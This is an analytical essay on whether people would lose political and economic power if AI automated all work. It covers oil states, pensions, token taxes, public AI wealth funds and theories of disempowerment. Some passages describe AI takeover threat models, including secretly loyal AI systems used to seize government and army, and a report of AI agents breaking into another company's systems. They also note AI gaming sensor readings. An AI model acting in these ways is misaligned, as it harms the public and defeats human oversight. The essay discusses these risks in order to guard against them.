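Alaska suggests that governments don't listen only to people who pay them taxes. Residents kept their political influence after the state repealed its income tax in 1980, and the dividend it pays them from its oil fund became one of the main issues in state politics. After oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker cut the 2016 payment by about half, and in 2018 Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after promising bigger dividends. But Alaska's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the constitution protects the fund but not the dividend, so the payment still depends on each year's budget.

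In both places, people could claim the money because they controlled the government before the money arrived. If a country waits until machines supply most of its revenue, its citizens may already be easier to ignore by the time it sets up such a fund. Alaska also had protections that a country could not count on. Its residents could move to another state, and its governor had no army that could defy Washington.

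### Pensioners and the vote

Pensioners are the best evidence that people can stop working and still have political influence. In 2010 the British government promised to raise the basic state pension each year by inflation, earnings growth or 2.5%, whichever was highest, and governments have kept that promise in most years. In 2016 the government froze most working-age benefits for four years. Pensioners got a better deal than working-age claimants, even though many of those claimants had jobs and so could have gone on strike, unlike pensioners.

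About three-quarters of Americans aged 65 or over voted in the 2024 presidential election, compared with fewer than half of those aged 18 to 24. Politicians who want to win therefore have good reason to protect pensions, whether or not the economy needs older people's work.

But pensioners' votes may count partly because governments still need other people's work. If a government cancelled elections so that it could stop paying pensions, angry workers could strike or refuse to pay tax, and soldiers might disobey orders.

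China gives a rough idea of how a government treats old people who can't vote it out. In 2023 the basic pension for farmers and others without formal jobs averaged a little over 200 yuan a month, or about $30. Retired urban employees received more than ten times as much on average, but they had paid in far more, so politics can't explain the whole gap. Still, without votes to protect them, old people received pensions that depended heavily on the work they had done.

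Drawing on work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, Carvalho argues that European elites gave up wealth and power in the 19th and 20th centuries to prevent riots and strikes. On this account, the power to withhold their labour helped many people win the vote. People may keep the vote even if they lose that power. British pensioners have kept theirs for decades after retiring, although always in a country where most other adults worked.

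If nobody worked, nearly every voter would depend on a public income, as many pensioners do now, and a party that proposed to cut it would probably lose badly. As long as elections decided who governed, people without jobs could be a more powerful voting bloc than pensioners are now, but the danger is that elections would no longer decide much.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described how a government could provide for people who no longer control it. In her scenario, political parties use AI systems from large technology companies to choose their candidates, and the systems favour candidates the companies like. The candidates then compete over who will give voters the most generous handouts. People are content because they are getting richer, while a small group decides foreign policy and what the country invests in.

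### People who can refuse an order

A ruler who can pay for an army with oil money doesn't need taxpayers but still needs people to serve in it, which limits what the ruler can do. *Gradual Disempowerment* points out that a government can't do too much harm to the families of its own soldiers and police, and that soldiers and police can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow it.

South Korea came close to testing this in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. A commander later testified that Yoon had told him to have legislators dragged out. The troops didn't do it, and the legislators voted to end martial law within hours.

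Refusal can stop a government only if too many people refuse for it to replace them. In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The Chinese government imprisoned him, and other commanders carried out the order.

Hadshar thinks AI would remove one of the main limits on power, which is the need for other people's cooperation. Staging a coup or invading a country today takes many people, and the worse the plan is, the harder it is to recruit them. A small group with enough capable machines would not have to persuade anyone else.

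She describes two ways this could go wrong. The head of an AI company might secretly train its systems to be loyal to him and have each generation pass that loyalty to the next. If the company then supplied these systems to the government and the army, he could take control of both. Or a president might openly insist that the government's systems obey him instead of the law. He could then cancel an election, and many of the officials and judges who might have objected would already have lost their jobs to machines.

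Weapons have changed the balance between rulers and subjects before. *The Intelligence Curse* recounts research by McInnes and colleagues on the ancient world. Bronze was scarce, so the small elite who could afford bronze weapons dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm armies of ordinary men, and power became more widely spread. An automated army could reverse this, because its strength would depend on how many machines a ruler could buy rather than how many people would fight.

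Governments are already using AI to strengthen their police. Carvalho cites research showing that local governments in China buy facial-recognition systems after unrest, and that the purchases reduce later protests. People still have to make the arrests, but if machines could do that too, a ruler in the position of Oman's sultan would have less reason to buy off a revolt with hospitals and schools.

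Military machines could also refuse orders if developers trained them to obey the constitution, and a well-made system could be less susceptible to threats or bribes than a young conscript. But a general has to win over or replace many soldiers to overcome their objections, while someone who controlled the training of a machine army could remove the objection from every copy at once.

Automating soldiers and police is a separate danger from losing the tax revenue that workers provide. A government could still collect most of its money from workers and become much harder to remove if it no longer needed human soldiers. A government could also get all its revenue from machines and remain answerable to voters if its soldiers, police and judges refused to help it cancel an election.

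### Whether neglect is likely

Drago and Laine write that once powerful organisations adopt general AI, "they will lose their incentives to invest in people". They also accept that incentives alone don't determine what a society does, because cultures and institutions are slow to change. The evidence from oil supports their fear mainly for dictatorships, where revenue that doesn't depend on citizens has helped rulers stay in power since about 1980. Even these rulers don't always neglect their people, as Oman's ruler spent heavily on his.

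Established democracies may stop serving people whose work they no longer need, but the record doesn't show that they will. Oil has not usually made them less democratic, and Alaska's voters kept their influence while paying no state income tax. But every government in these studies relied on human soldiers and officials, and most needed many workers as well. Their experience is therefore weak evidence about a government that needed none of these people, and it can't rule out Carvalho's scenario.

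People outside the countries that own the machines would be worse off, because they could not vote there. Hadshar points out that rich countries already let people in poor ones starve, although preventing it would cost them little. Rich countries do send some aid, but their governments have never depended on the people who receive it. The recipients' own governments might want to help but, as Hanson warned, could have little to tax.

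## Are institutions responding, and can they respond in time?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that people will have time to respond to a slow loss of influence. As it happened, they could learn which fears were justified, and they would have much better AI to help them than they have today. He therefore suggests leaving most of the work on gradual disempowerment until the process is under way. He wants people to prepare now for a seizure of power, whether by an AI system or by people using one, because it might become obvious only once it was too late to resist.

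### A warning that might come late

Institutions may face little pressure to respond early, because the early stages of automation can look good for workers. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages fall only after machines can do most tasks. A worker who judged the economy by her pay would see no reason to demand a new system of public support until shortly before she needed it.

People might also lose the means to respond while they waited. A *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author told Davidson that someone who loses her savings can still work, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. People without wages would therefore depend more on the state's protection than workers do, and they couldn't strike to get it. Another reply was that truthful AI advisers might not help much, since political leaders regularly appoint and listen to bad human ones.

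Subramanyam Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* describes a different way institutions can lose the ability to respond. "Policy myopia" means dealing with visible crises and neglecting slower, larger problems. Suppose a labour ministry employs ten economists to study long-term risks, but the minister moves most of them to emergency work whenever a big employer closes. The best ones leave, and the ministry buys forecasts from an AI system instead. Ten years later, nobody there can tell whether the forecasts are any good, and rebuilding the team would take money needed for the next emergency. The system still applies whatever values its designers gave it at the start.

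Sahoo simulated this process. Without countermeasures, human capacity fell past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years. With procedures for challenging decisions and guaranteed attention for high-impact problems, it took 25 to 35 years. These figures aren't forecasts, because Sahoo assumed that each loss makes the next more likely and didn't use data from real governments. Sahoo proposes giving long-term institutions budgets that only a supermajority can change, and requiring human deliberation on some important decisions even when it is slower. Independent central banks already have some protection of this kind.

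American politics in 2026 only partly fits the theory. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) cites a poll in which about 73% of voters opposed data centres in their communities. Data centres are easy to see, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the hostility to them is largely an outlet for wider economic fears. However, politicians in both parties have also started proposing ways to share AI companies' wealth, even though unemployment is low.

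### What governments had done by December 2026

Most of the new rules deal with dangerous AI systems. The measures that deal with lost wages or ownership are mostly proposals.

| Measure | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents; protects whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Requires safety plans, and incident reports within 72 hours |
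| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Adds yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| White House Accord | Companies signed it in September 2026 | Asks for internal controls and outside auditors |
| Manchester Compact | Britain plans to seek it in 2027 | Would commit countries to human oversight of AI |
| Trump Accounts | Enacted in 2025 | Give American children investment accounts |
| Public wealth funds for AI shares | Proposed | Would give the public part of AI companies' profits |
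| Token taxes and basic income | Proposed | Would raise revenue from AI use and pay people without wages |

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes the three state laws as transparency legislation. They require developers to disclose what they do about certain dangers, but developers can still release their products. He now wants the federal government to be able to block dangerous systems, much as aviation regulators can ground aircraft.

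The Accord has even less force. According to The National, it was labelled "morally binding", and it encourages companies to monitor models during training and to have an independent committee oversee those doing the monitoring. Reuters reported on December 3 that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. President Trump has opposed AI regulation and in December 2025 signed an order against "burdensome" state rules.

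None of this would slow the replacement of workers by safe machines. A system could comply with all three laws and the Accord and still replace every accountant in Chicago.

The Manchester Compact more directly addresses the fear that people will lose control. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced the plan on November 30 and said that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact's effect will depend largely on what countries accept as oversight, because a government could sign it and change very little if a human signature on a machine's decision is enough.

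### Help for workers and shares for children

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published alongside Amodei's essay, ties help for workers to the unemployment rate. When unemployment is around 5%, Anthropic proposes training grants, easier licensing for skilled occupations, rewards for firms that keep and retrain staff, and wage insurance, which compensates people who have to take worse-paid work. If a clerk earning $80,000 lost her job and found another at $50,000, a policy that covered half the loss would pay her $15,000 a year. At 10% unemployment, the priority becomes larger unemployment benefits. The government would turn to basic income, public wealth funds or other ways of sharing equity only if unemployment reached unprecedented levels.

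Retraining and wage insurance depend on the worker finding another job, so they could help during a slow transition but not once machines do everything more cheaply than people. The unemployment rate may also be a poor warning sign, since it has stayed low while office employment has shrunk. Anthropic accepts that governments should also watch wages, labour's share of income and the number of people looking for work.

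The United States has already enacted one policy that gives people capital. Under the Trump Accounts programme, the government puts $1,000 into an account for each child born between 2025 and 2028, and families and donors can add more. The National reports that the Treasury wants to enrol up to 60 million children automatically. If the $1,000 grew at 5% a year, it would be worth about $2,400 when the child turned 18, enough to yield $120 a year. If full automation raised returns to 20%, it would be worth about $26,600 and yield $5,300 a year. The accounts can currently hold only index funds, which exclude AI companies that aren't in the index. Adults, who would lose their wages first, can't open an account for themselves.

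Private pledges are smaller still. Elon Musk promised every American child one SpaceX share, then worth about $146. Anthropic said in October that it would put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, if shareholders approved, and might add more as the company grew. At a valuation of $1.3 trillion, the 5% would be worth about $190 per American, but Anthropic could give the money to charities instead of directly to the public.

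### Who would own the public's shares?

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a national wealth fund that would invest for the public, and suggested higher taxes on large capital gains and perhaps on automated labour (Fortune, April 2026). Fortune (June 2026) describes a related plan under which AI companies would voluntarily give the federal government a stake of between 1% and 5%, according to industry sources. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed offering 5% of the company and suggested that other leading companies do the same.

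Senator Bernie Sanders wants far more. According to an article in LPE Project, a publication on law and political economy, his plan would take a 50% stake in each of the largest AI companies, worth an estimated $7 trillion in total. Each company would pay a tax in new shares rather than cash. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to a public trust, leaving the existing owners with half the company. The article cites a 1929 precedent in which the US Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells.

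A stake of $7 trillion comes to about $20,600 per American. At a 5% return it would pay each person roughly $1,000 a year, or $3,000 for a family of three. That wouldn't replace a wage, but it would grow with the companies, and it is more than a hundred times as large as Anthropic's pledge.

Owning half a company wouldn't necessarily give the public half the votes. Anthropic's ordinary shares can never carry more than 49.9% of the vote, so a trust that held half of them would have about a quarter, unless the law gave it more.

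The government also regulates the companies it would own. In CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, compares this to a referee with a stake in the teams. He says the administration acquired its 41 stakes without approval from Congress. A government that relied on AI dividends might hesitate to restrain AI companies, even if voters wanted it to. Windfall Trust's *Brief #12* lists such incentives among the open problems with both Trump's and Sanders's approaches. It also lists inequality between countries, because the shares would benefit only Americans.

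### A tax on tokens

Other countries could still tax the AI their people use. Irwin and colleagues propose taxing tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. AI companies already count tokens to bill their customers. If a customer used $20 worth of tokens and the tax was 10%, the AI company would owe the government $2. The company might raise its prices to recover some of the cost.

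The country where the customer lives would collect the tax. Greece would tax a Greek customer's tokens even if the model ran in Texas and the company had moved its profits to a tax haven. This partly answers Hanson's worry that governments outside a few AI centres would have little to tax. The tax would apply only to companies above a certain revenue.

An AI company could avoid a token tax by charging customers for all their tokens and reporting fewer to the tax office, or by saying that it had used a cheaper model. Some models also produce long hidden reasoning before they answer, and outsiders can't count those tokens. Irwin and colleagues want the cloud companies that run the models to keep their own records and check the reports. If the records didn't settle the matter, officials would charge tax on the average number of tokens for that kind of model, a method borrowed from Norway's oil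 taxes. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model itself. Irwin and colleagues concede that researchers haven't yet worked out how to make the first two checks reliable.

A company could also download an open model and run it on its own computers, so there would be no sale to tax. Detecting this might require an international register of advanced chips. The United States has also threatened tariffs against countries that taxed its digital companies, which is a further obstacle for small countries. Irwin and colleagues think a group as large as the European Union could withstand such pressure.

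They want governments to legislate early, while governments still depend on workers and have a reason to look after them. But they also suggest phasing the tax in only once AI profits reach transformative levels, to avoid discouraging investment. A law could do both by setting the profit threshold now, but companies would then have years to lobby for a higher one.

A larger weakness is that the tax covers only final consumption, so businesses that use AI to produce something else don't pay it. An insurer could replace a thousand claims clerks with software and owe no token tax. Irwin and colleagues exempt business use because taxing it would distort production. That is a respectable economic reason, but the exemption means the tax would do little to discourage firms from replacing staff. A general consumption tax would at least apply to the insurance policies that the software helped to sell.

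They prefer to tax tokens rather than computing operations, because under a tax on operations a company could halve its bill by halving the computing behind each answer, while displacing just as much human work. But their own tax is a percentage of the price, so if competition halved the price of a token, the tax collected on it would halve too.

### The same income with more or less control

Governments would also have to decide how to distribute the money. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares the main proposals by how much control they give people over the machines that produce the income.

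In a hypothetical country of one million people where a single machine-run company earns $30 billion a year, the government could provide each person with $15,000 a year in three ways. It could tax half of the earnings and pay everyone a basic income, put half of the shares into a public fund and pay out the dividends, or divide those shares equally among the citizens, who would receive the dividends directly.

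The company might then move abroad, or a new government might want to spend the money on something else. Under a basic income, people would own no part of the company. They could vote for politicians who promise to tax and regulate it, but if those politicians lost or broke their promise, people would have nothing to sell and no work to withhold. A public fund would still receive dividends after the company moved and could vote at its shareholder meetings, but people could control the fund only through the government. If people owned the shares themselves, they would receive the dividends and vote directly.

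This ranking isn't strict. A million small shareholders might have no more influence than the teacher with the airline shares, while one fund with half the votes could replace the board. Trammell and Ho accept that a democratic fund using its votes forcefully might give citizens more say than scattered shares would.

Their most extreme proposal would also give each owner a device that could direct, stop or even destroy some of the machines. People could then switch off machines much as workers now go on strike. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that this could be immensely dangerous if done badly, and use it mainly to show how far control could go. They say nobody recommends the opposite extreme, relying on charity from the owners.

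Trammell and Ho give three reasons why a government might hand out capital instead of a basic income, even though people could use the income to buy shares themselves. People who are used to relying on wages might save too little. Widespread ownership would protect everyone, including people who would rather have had the cash, from a few very rich owners. And a large fund can invest in private companies that are closed to small savers.

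Davidson sketched a similar scheme in which the government would tax AI, give everyone money, and require them by law to invest it and spend only the returns. People would then have an income that the government didn't need to approve each year, although they would still need courts to protect their shares.

Trammell and Ho don't think basic income is bound to fail, since rich countries already support many people whose work has little market value. They suggest that wealthy people could keep funding this support even if they no longer needed workers, because those who pay their taxes fund a legal system that punishes those who don't. But Trammell and Ho would rather not rely on the wealthy continuing to cooperate.

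### Anthropic's six-week delay

All these schemes take time to set up. AI companies could allow more time by slowing down, but competition is supposed to prevent this. In a July 2026 letter, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of coordinating the pace of AI development.

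On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he called the delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models and will wait 14 days before using each one for research meant to make later models more capable.

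The company's shares rose by 15.9% that day, though Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that index funds had to buy them at the close because a major index was adding the company. It also objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check when training was due to start or when it does start. But the delay is probably real, because Anthropic's October filing had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there could have brought legal trouble.

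Anthropic and OpenAI have both held back, so competing companies are evidently capable of some restraint. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training after its agents broke into another company's systems. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model in September because its researchers had safety concerns.

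The restraint has been small, though. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks it is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues.

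| Measure | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for all companies | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Amodei wants Congress to impose the longer wait on every leading company. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model and finds that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months. Researchers would keep using the previous AI system, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates come from one model, so their agreement doesn't make them much more reliable, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is wide.

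Longer delays would need agreement between rivals, including China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model of two racing countries in which agreement becomes harder as the winner's advantage grows. Each side also has to be able to check the other. The article compares this with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them, but not underground. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

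These delays were about security and alignment, and none of the companies presented them as a way to protect jobs. Holding back to protect jobs would be harder, because a company may damage itself by releasing a dangerous model but makes money by selling a good replacement for clerks.

### Money in politics

AI companies and their backers are also paying to influence the rules. Leading the Future, a group of political committees whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025. It wants national rules instead of state laws, and it campaigned against Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards. These sums predate most of the November election campaign, so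 the final totals are probably higher.

*Gradual Disempowerment* warned that companies would use their profits to shape the law in this way. But the industry is divided, at least on safety, and New York's governor signed a softened version of the RAISE Act despite the opposition. A proposal to take half of every large AI company's shares might unite the industry against it. Anthropic favours stricter safety rules and says it would help fund support for workers, but that doesn't commit it to giving up half its equity.

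### Cheques first, ownership later

Governments can send people money quickly. In 2020 the American government began paying most adults $1,200 about three weeks after Congress passed the law. Policy myopia may help, because politicians can't easily overlook millions of people who have lost their jobs. But the government borrowed that money, and lenders expected taxpayers to keep earning wages. A permanent income would need a new source of revenue, but the token tax and its alternatives are still proposals.

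Ownership takes longer to arrange than cash payments. According to The Fulcrum, public wealth funds typically leave their investments to grow for 5 to 15 years. Alaskans waited six years for their first dividend. In Korinek and Suh's scenario where machines learn to do everything within five years, wages collapse after about three. Waiting 60 to 90 days between models would delay that collapse by a few months. If automation came that fast, people would live at first on whatever cash the government chose to pay, the arrangement that gives them the least control. They would then have to win shares and votes from owners who no longer needed their work.

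Even so, rich countries could probably keep their people out of poverty if they found a way to tax the machines. They already have the offices and systems to make the payments, and voters would notice at once if the money didn't arrive.

Keeping people in charge looks less likely. The state laws give officials and the public more information about AI companies, and Amodei's proposals would let a government block a dangerous model. Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that even companies that promised outside evaluators the same access as employees haven't fully provided it. Sahoo recommends that ministries keep enough skilled people to question the advice they get from machines, but none of the laws or accords in the table requires this. Keeping those people would cost money every year, and a ministry that stopped might not notice any harm until it needed to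 overrule a machine and no longer had anyone who could.

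## Would people have lost power?

Whether people would have lost power depends on what "power" means. A government that can no longer overrule its machines might still reliably pay everyone a generous income, and the recipients could be healthier and more comfortable than anyone alive today.

A tenant in a warm, well-kept flat has the power to get much of what she wants, such as a good night's sleep or dinner with friends. Her landlord has power over her, because he can make her give up her dog by threatening not to renew the lease. If she can vote for a law against unfair evictions, she also has some power to change the arrangements she lives under. A kinder landlord and a bigger flat would give her more of what she wants, but wouldn't give her more say over those arrangements.

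People who expect no loss of power usually mean the ability to get what one wants, which machines could increase enormously, while those who fear a loss usually mean the ability to change how society is arranged.

### Bales's three forms of disempowerment

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) describes domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement as ways people could lose power to machines. Domination is illegitimate power over somebody. A basketball coach has power over the players but doesn't dominate them, because they agree to follow orders that make them better at the game. Some philosophers think that being able to impose orders on people is enough to dominate them, even if no order is ever given. For example, a tenant may worry that her landlord will make her give up her dog, even if he has never mentioned it. On this view, even friendly machines would dominate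 people if the machines could overrule them at will.

People are incapacitated when they lose the ability to build a good life, for example because they can't get food and shelter or form friendships. Disenfranchisement, as Bales uses the word, means that humanity as a whole loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Humanity would still have influence in this sense if one human dictator made all those decisions. Davidson's argument that aligned machines would leave humans in charge is therefore an argument that humanity would not be disenfranchised, and it could be correct even if nearly eight billion people had no say.

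Bales also explains why machines could gain power without people losing any. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and influential, and her patients gain years of life. Only power over others has to come at somebody's expense. Most arguments that machines will seek power concern their ability to get things done, so these arguments need a further step to show that people would lose anything.

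Bales thinks machines would have a reason to give people orders if they were strong enough to control people but could still benefit from human work or be threatened by human resistance. Full automation would remove much of the reason to control human work. But machines could also harm people without giving orders, by taking resources people need. For example, a machine that sought unlimited electricity could leave a town in the dark. Bales considers it an open question whether machines will have such unlimited aims.

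People could also lose influence without becoming worse off. In one of Bales's examples, they go on running a flourishing Earth while machines use the rest of the Milky Way to build a far larger civilisation. People would then have no say in most of what happened. Bales leaves open whether this should count as disempowerment.

### Control without controlling the machines

People can lose control even if no machine gains it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, by Ze Shen Chin and three colleagues, defines control as the ability to set plausibly achievable goals and to achieve them reliably. Luck doesn't count, and neither does an outcome that would have happened anyway, such as the sunrise.

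By this definition, people can control an outcome without controlling the machines that produce it. Suppose a town lets an AI system that no resident understands run its waterworks. The residents can still control whether they have clean water if they can set the standard and change it later, notice when the water is bad, and do something about it. They also need enough spare capacity to cope with a drought or a burst pipe, and an AI system that works towards clean water rather than just low contamination readings.

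If the residents' only information about the water came from the AI's own sensors, they might not notice when something went wrong. They would have lost reliable control even if the AI had no goal of taking it. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts overwhelmed by AI-generated fake evidence. Judges could become unable to establish what happened, even if no machine gained power over the courts.

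A weakness of this definition is that people can lower their goals to match what they can get. A prisoner who wants only his dinner achieves his goal every day. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and his colleagues worry that machine-made entertainment could become so compelling that people would consume culture without helping to create it. Such people might get everything they wanted while gradually losing influence over what they wanted. Chin and colleagues do count replacing productive goals with unproductive ones as a possible loss of control, but somebody has to judge which goals are productive.

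### When the loss is permanent

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki count disempowerment as permanent only if people have no realistic means of regaining their influence. Neither letting machines make decisions nor temporarily losing control meets that standard. For example, Norwegians had very little say in how Germany ran their country between 1940 and 1945, but they then regained self-government.

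The Norwegians had help from the countries that defeated Germany. If machines ran every country, no outside power could rescue people, so they would need to keep their own means of regaining control. These might include experts who could run essential services without the machines and elections whose winners could still change the machines' instructions.

It would be difficult to know in advance whether a loss was permanent. The Sienickis point out that people who hadn't recovered their influence by a particular date might still do so later, so anyone who calls a loss permanent has to explain why every route to recovery would stay closed. This standard is sensible for describing a past loss but poor for deciding when to act, because conclusive evidence might arrive only after people could no longer use it.

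### Four people before and after full automation

If machines took over all paid work while courts still protected property and governments still held elections, how much power people lost would depend on what they had before. A warehouse packer with no savings, a retired nurse with some shares, the founder of a delivery company who holds most of its votes, and a man who lives on disability benefit would all start from different positions.

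| Person | Can withhold | Can sell | Can vote on | Can sue over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packer, before | Her work | Her work | Governments and strikes | Unpaid wages or unlawful dismissal |
| Packer, after | Nothing that employers need | Her work, for no more than a machine costs | Governments | Public benefits wrongly refused |
| Nurse, before | New investment | Her shares | Governments and, barely, company boards | Fraud by directors |
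| Nurse, after | New investment | Her shares | The same | The same, if anyone can detect it |
| Founder, before | Consent to a merger | Control of the company | Governments and the company's board | Theft or breach of duty by managers |
| Founder, after | Consent to a merger | Control of the company | The same | Theft, or harm from faulty machines |
| Man on benefit, before | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Governments | A payment wrongly refused |
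| Man on benefit, after | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Governments | A payment wrongly refused |

The packer loses the most. Today she can refuse a night shift, and if enough of her colleagues join her, the warehouse stops. After automation, the warehouse can run without them. She keeps her vote, but unless the government or somebody else supports her, she may not be able to afford food, which would be incapacitation in Bales's sense.

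The nurse's position changes very little, partly because she had little power before. Suppose she owns $77,400 of shares, the median holding among American families that own any. A 5% return would earn her about $3,900 a year. If she put it all into a company worth $2 trillion, with one vote for each share, she would have about one in every 26 million votes.

If her machines obey her, the founder gains some of the power that her workers lost. She can still choose the board and sell control of the company, and she no longer has drivers who can strike or managers who can refuse an order. She would be in a weaker position if she no longer understood what the machines were doing.

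The man on benefit has the same rights after automation as before, but they may protect him less. He can go to court if an official stops his payment by mistake, but usually not if the legislature reduces the benefit for everyone. In 1960 the US Supreme Court upheld a law that took away Ephram Nestor's Social Security pension after the government deported him, although he had paid in for 19 years. The court ruled that he had no property right to the pension. He would have had a much stronger case if the government had instead seized shares he owned.

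Like a pensioner, the man also has some protection because other people work. Workers who might one day need the same benefit could strike to defend it, but nobody could do so after automation.

### Where the comparison with shareholders fails

The nurse is the best example for anyone who thinks people would lose nothing. She gets her dividends without controlling the company, since she has never run one and her vote has never decided who should. Most voters have a similar relationship with the state. They don't draft laws, and few could explain the tax code. If machines replaced managers and officials, and the results were at least as good, the nurse could reasonably ask what she had lost.

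Like most people of working age, the packer lives on her wages. Even if somebody gave her the nurse's shares to replace them, she would lose power, because the warehouse needed her work every night and no company would need her one vote in 26 million. Davidson's argument that human owners would stay powerful fits the founder much better than the nurse.

Shareholders also depend on a state that is separate from the companies they own. If directors cheat the nurse, she can sue them before a judge who doesn't work for them, or sell her shares and invest elsewhere. A citizen who thinks machines are running her country badly may have no independent judge to turn to, and moving abroad won't help if the same machines run other countries too.

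Suppose one AI system managed the nurse's company, drafted company law and advised the courts. She would keep every right listed in the table, but she would depend on the system's own advice to find out whether its decisions had wronged her.

### Would trustworthy machines make better decisions?

Davidson thinks people might be better off letting machines make decisions. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he describes humans as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and argues that well-aligned AI could do better in all three respects. He compares keeping people in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. He cares whether decisions are good for people, or are what people would have wanted, not who makes them.

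Parents make decisions for a ten-year-old partly because the child will grow up and take over, whereas people with an AI guardian might never catch up with the machines. A court can also remove a guardian who steals from a child, but people might have to rely on other machines to judge whether their AI guardian was treating them well.

Adults also value making their own decisions, even bad ones. In many countries, a competent adult can refuse an operation that would save her life, even though her surgeon knows far more about medicine. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) objects that even optimistic visions of life with superintelligent AI leave little room for this kind of self-determination.

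Davidson's argument also depends on the machines staying trustworthy. OpenAI argues that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). If people couldn't check what the system was doing, they would have to trust it to keep behaving well.

Davidson's case is much stronger if people can change their minds. A town that lets AI run its waterworks could keep a few engineers and an independent laboratory, and take back control if the water got worse. It would gain most of the benefit of better management without trusting the AI forever. But the engineers would need enough practice to take over.

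### What if machines earn their position?

In his Quillette essay, Hanson asks why people should object to machines running civilisation if the machines earned their positions fairly under present rules. People don't usually think an immigrant who builds a successful company has wronged the competitors she overtook. Hanson suspects that part of the fear of AI is prejudice against a new kind of mind. He thinks people have usually done better by trading with outsiders than by trying to dominate them.

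The strongest objection is that winning under the present rules doesn't show that those rules should stay the same. Governments often regulate a company that becomes the only supplier of water to a city, even if it bought every pipe honestly. The present rules also developed for competitors who couldn't copy themselves, so even a brilliant founder could run only a few companies at once. A machine that can copy itself might run ten thousand. People could reasonably change rules that had worked well among humans if they left most humans with nothing.

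Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks people should stay in charge because they built civilisation. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* says he calls this view "human chauvinism", and criticises him for not explaining what is valuable about human rule. His argument is also weak even if we accept its premise. Britain's landed families could have said that their ancestors built the country's great estates, but this wouldn't have given them a right to govern everyone else forever.

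Bales offers a better reason for caution. If machines had moral status and greatly outnumbered people, he thinks it might be just for them to have most of the influence. But it wouldn't follow that people should create them. Similarly, parents who have ten children must look after them all, but nobody is obliged to have that many.

### Does it matter if people fall behind?

Matthew Barnett argues that people could lose relative power without being harmed. He points out that economic growth during the Industrial Revolution allowed everyone else to become richer without aristocrats having to become poorer. He adds that machines' interests may also count morally, and that whether a being can feel is a better guide to this than whether it is made of flesh or silicon. A world in which people lived comfortably and machines flourished could then be better than one in which people kept all the power.

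The comparison with aristocrats is imperfect because nobody knows whether machines can feel anything, whereas the workers and merchants who gained from the aristocrats' decline certainly could. If machines can't, people might give up their influence without benefiting any other being. Another difference is that the aristocrats' descendants could become bankers or engineers and keep their vote, while people in a fully automated economy would have no new profession to move into.

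Ezra Klein describes an irreversible choice in a New York Times essay to test whether comfort is enough. Americans can press a button that would make them richer than ever and give them new medicines, cheap energy and perhaps a life without work. But pressing it would also make China so much more advanced than the United States that Americans could barely follow what was happening in science, the economy or world politics.

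Many Americans would probably refuse, and not only out of pride. China might treat them well for 50 years and then decide it wanted something they had, and by then they would have no way to stop it. Falling behind is more dangerous when the stronger side could later use its advantage.

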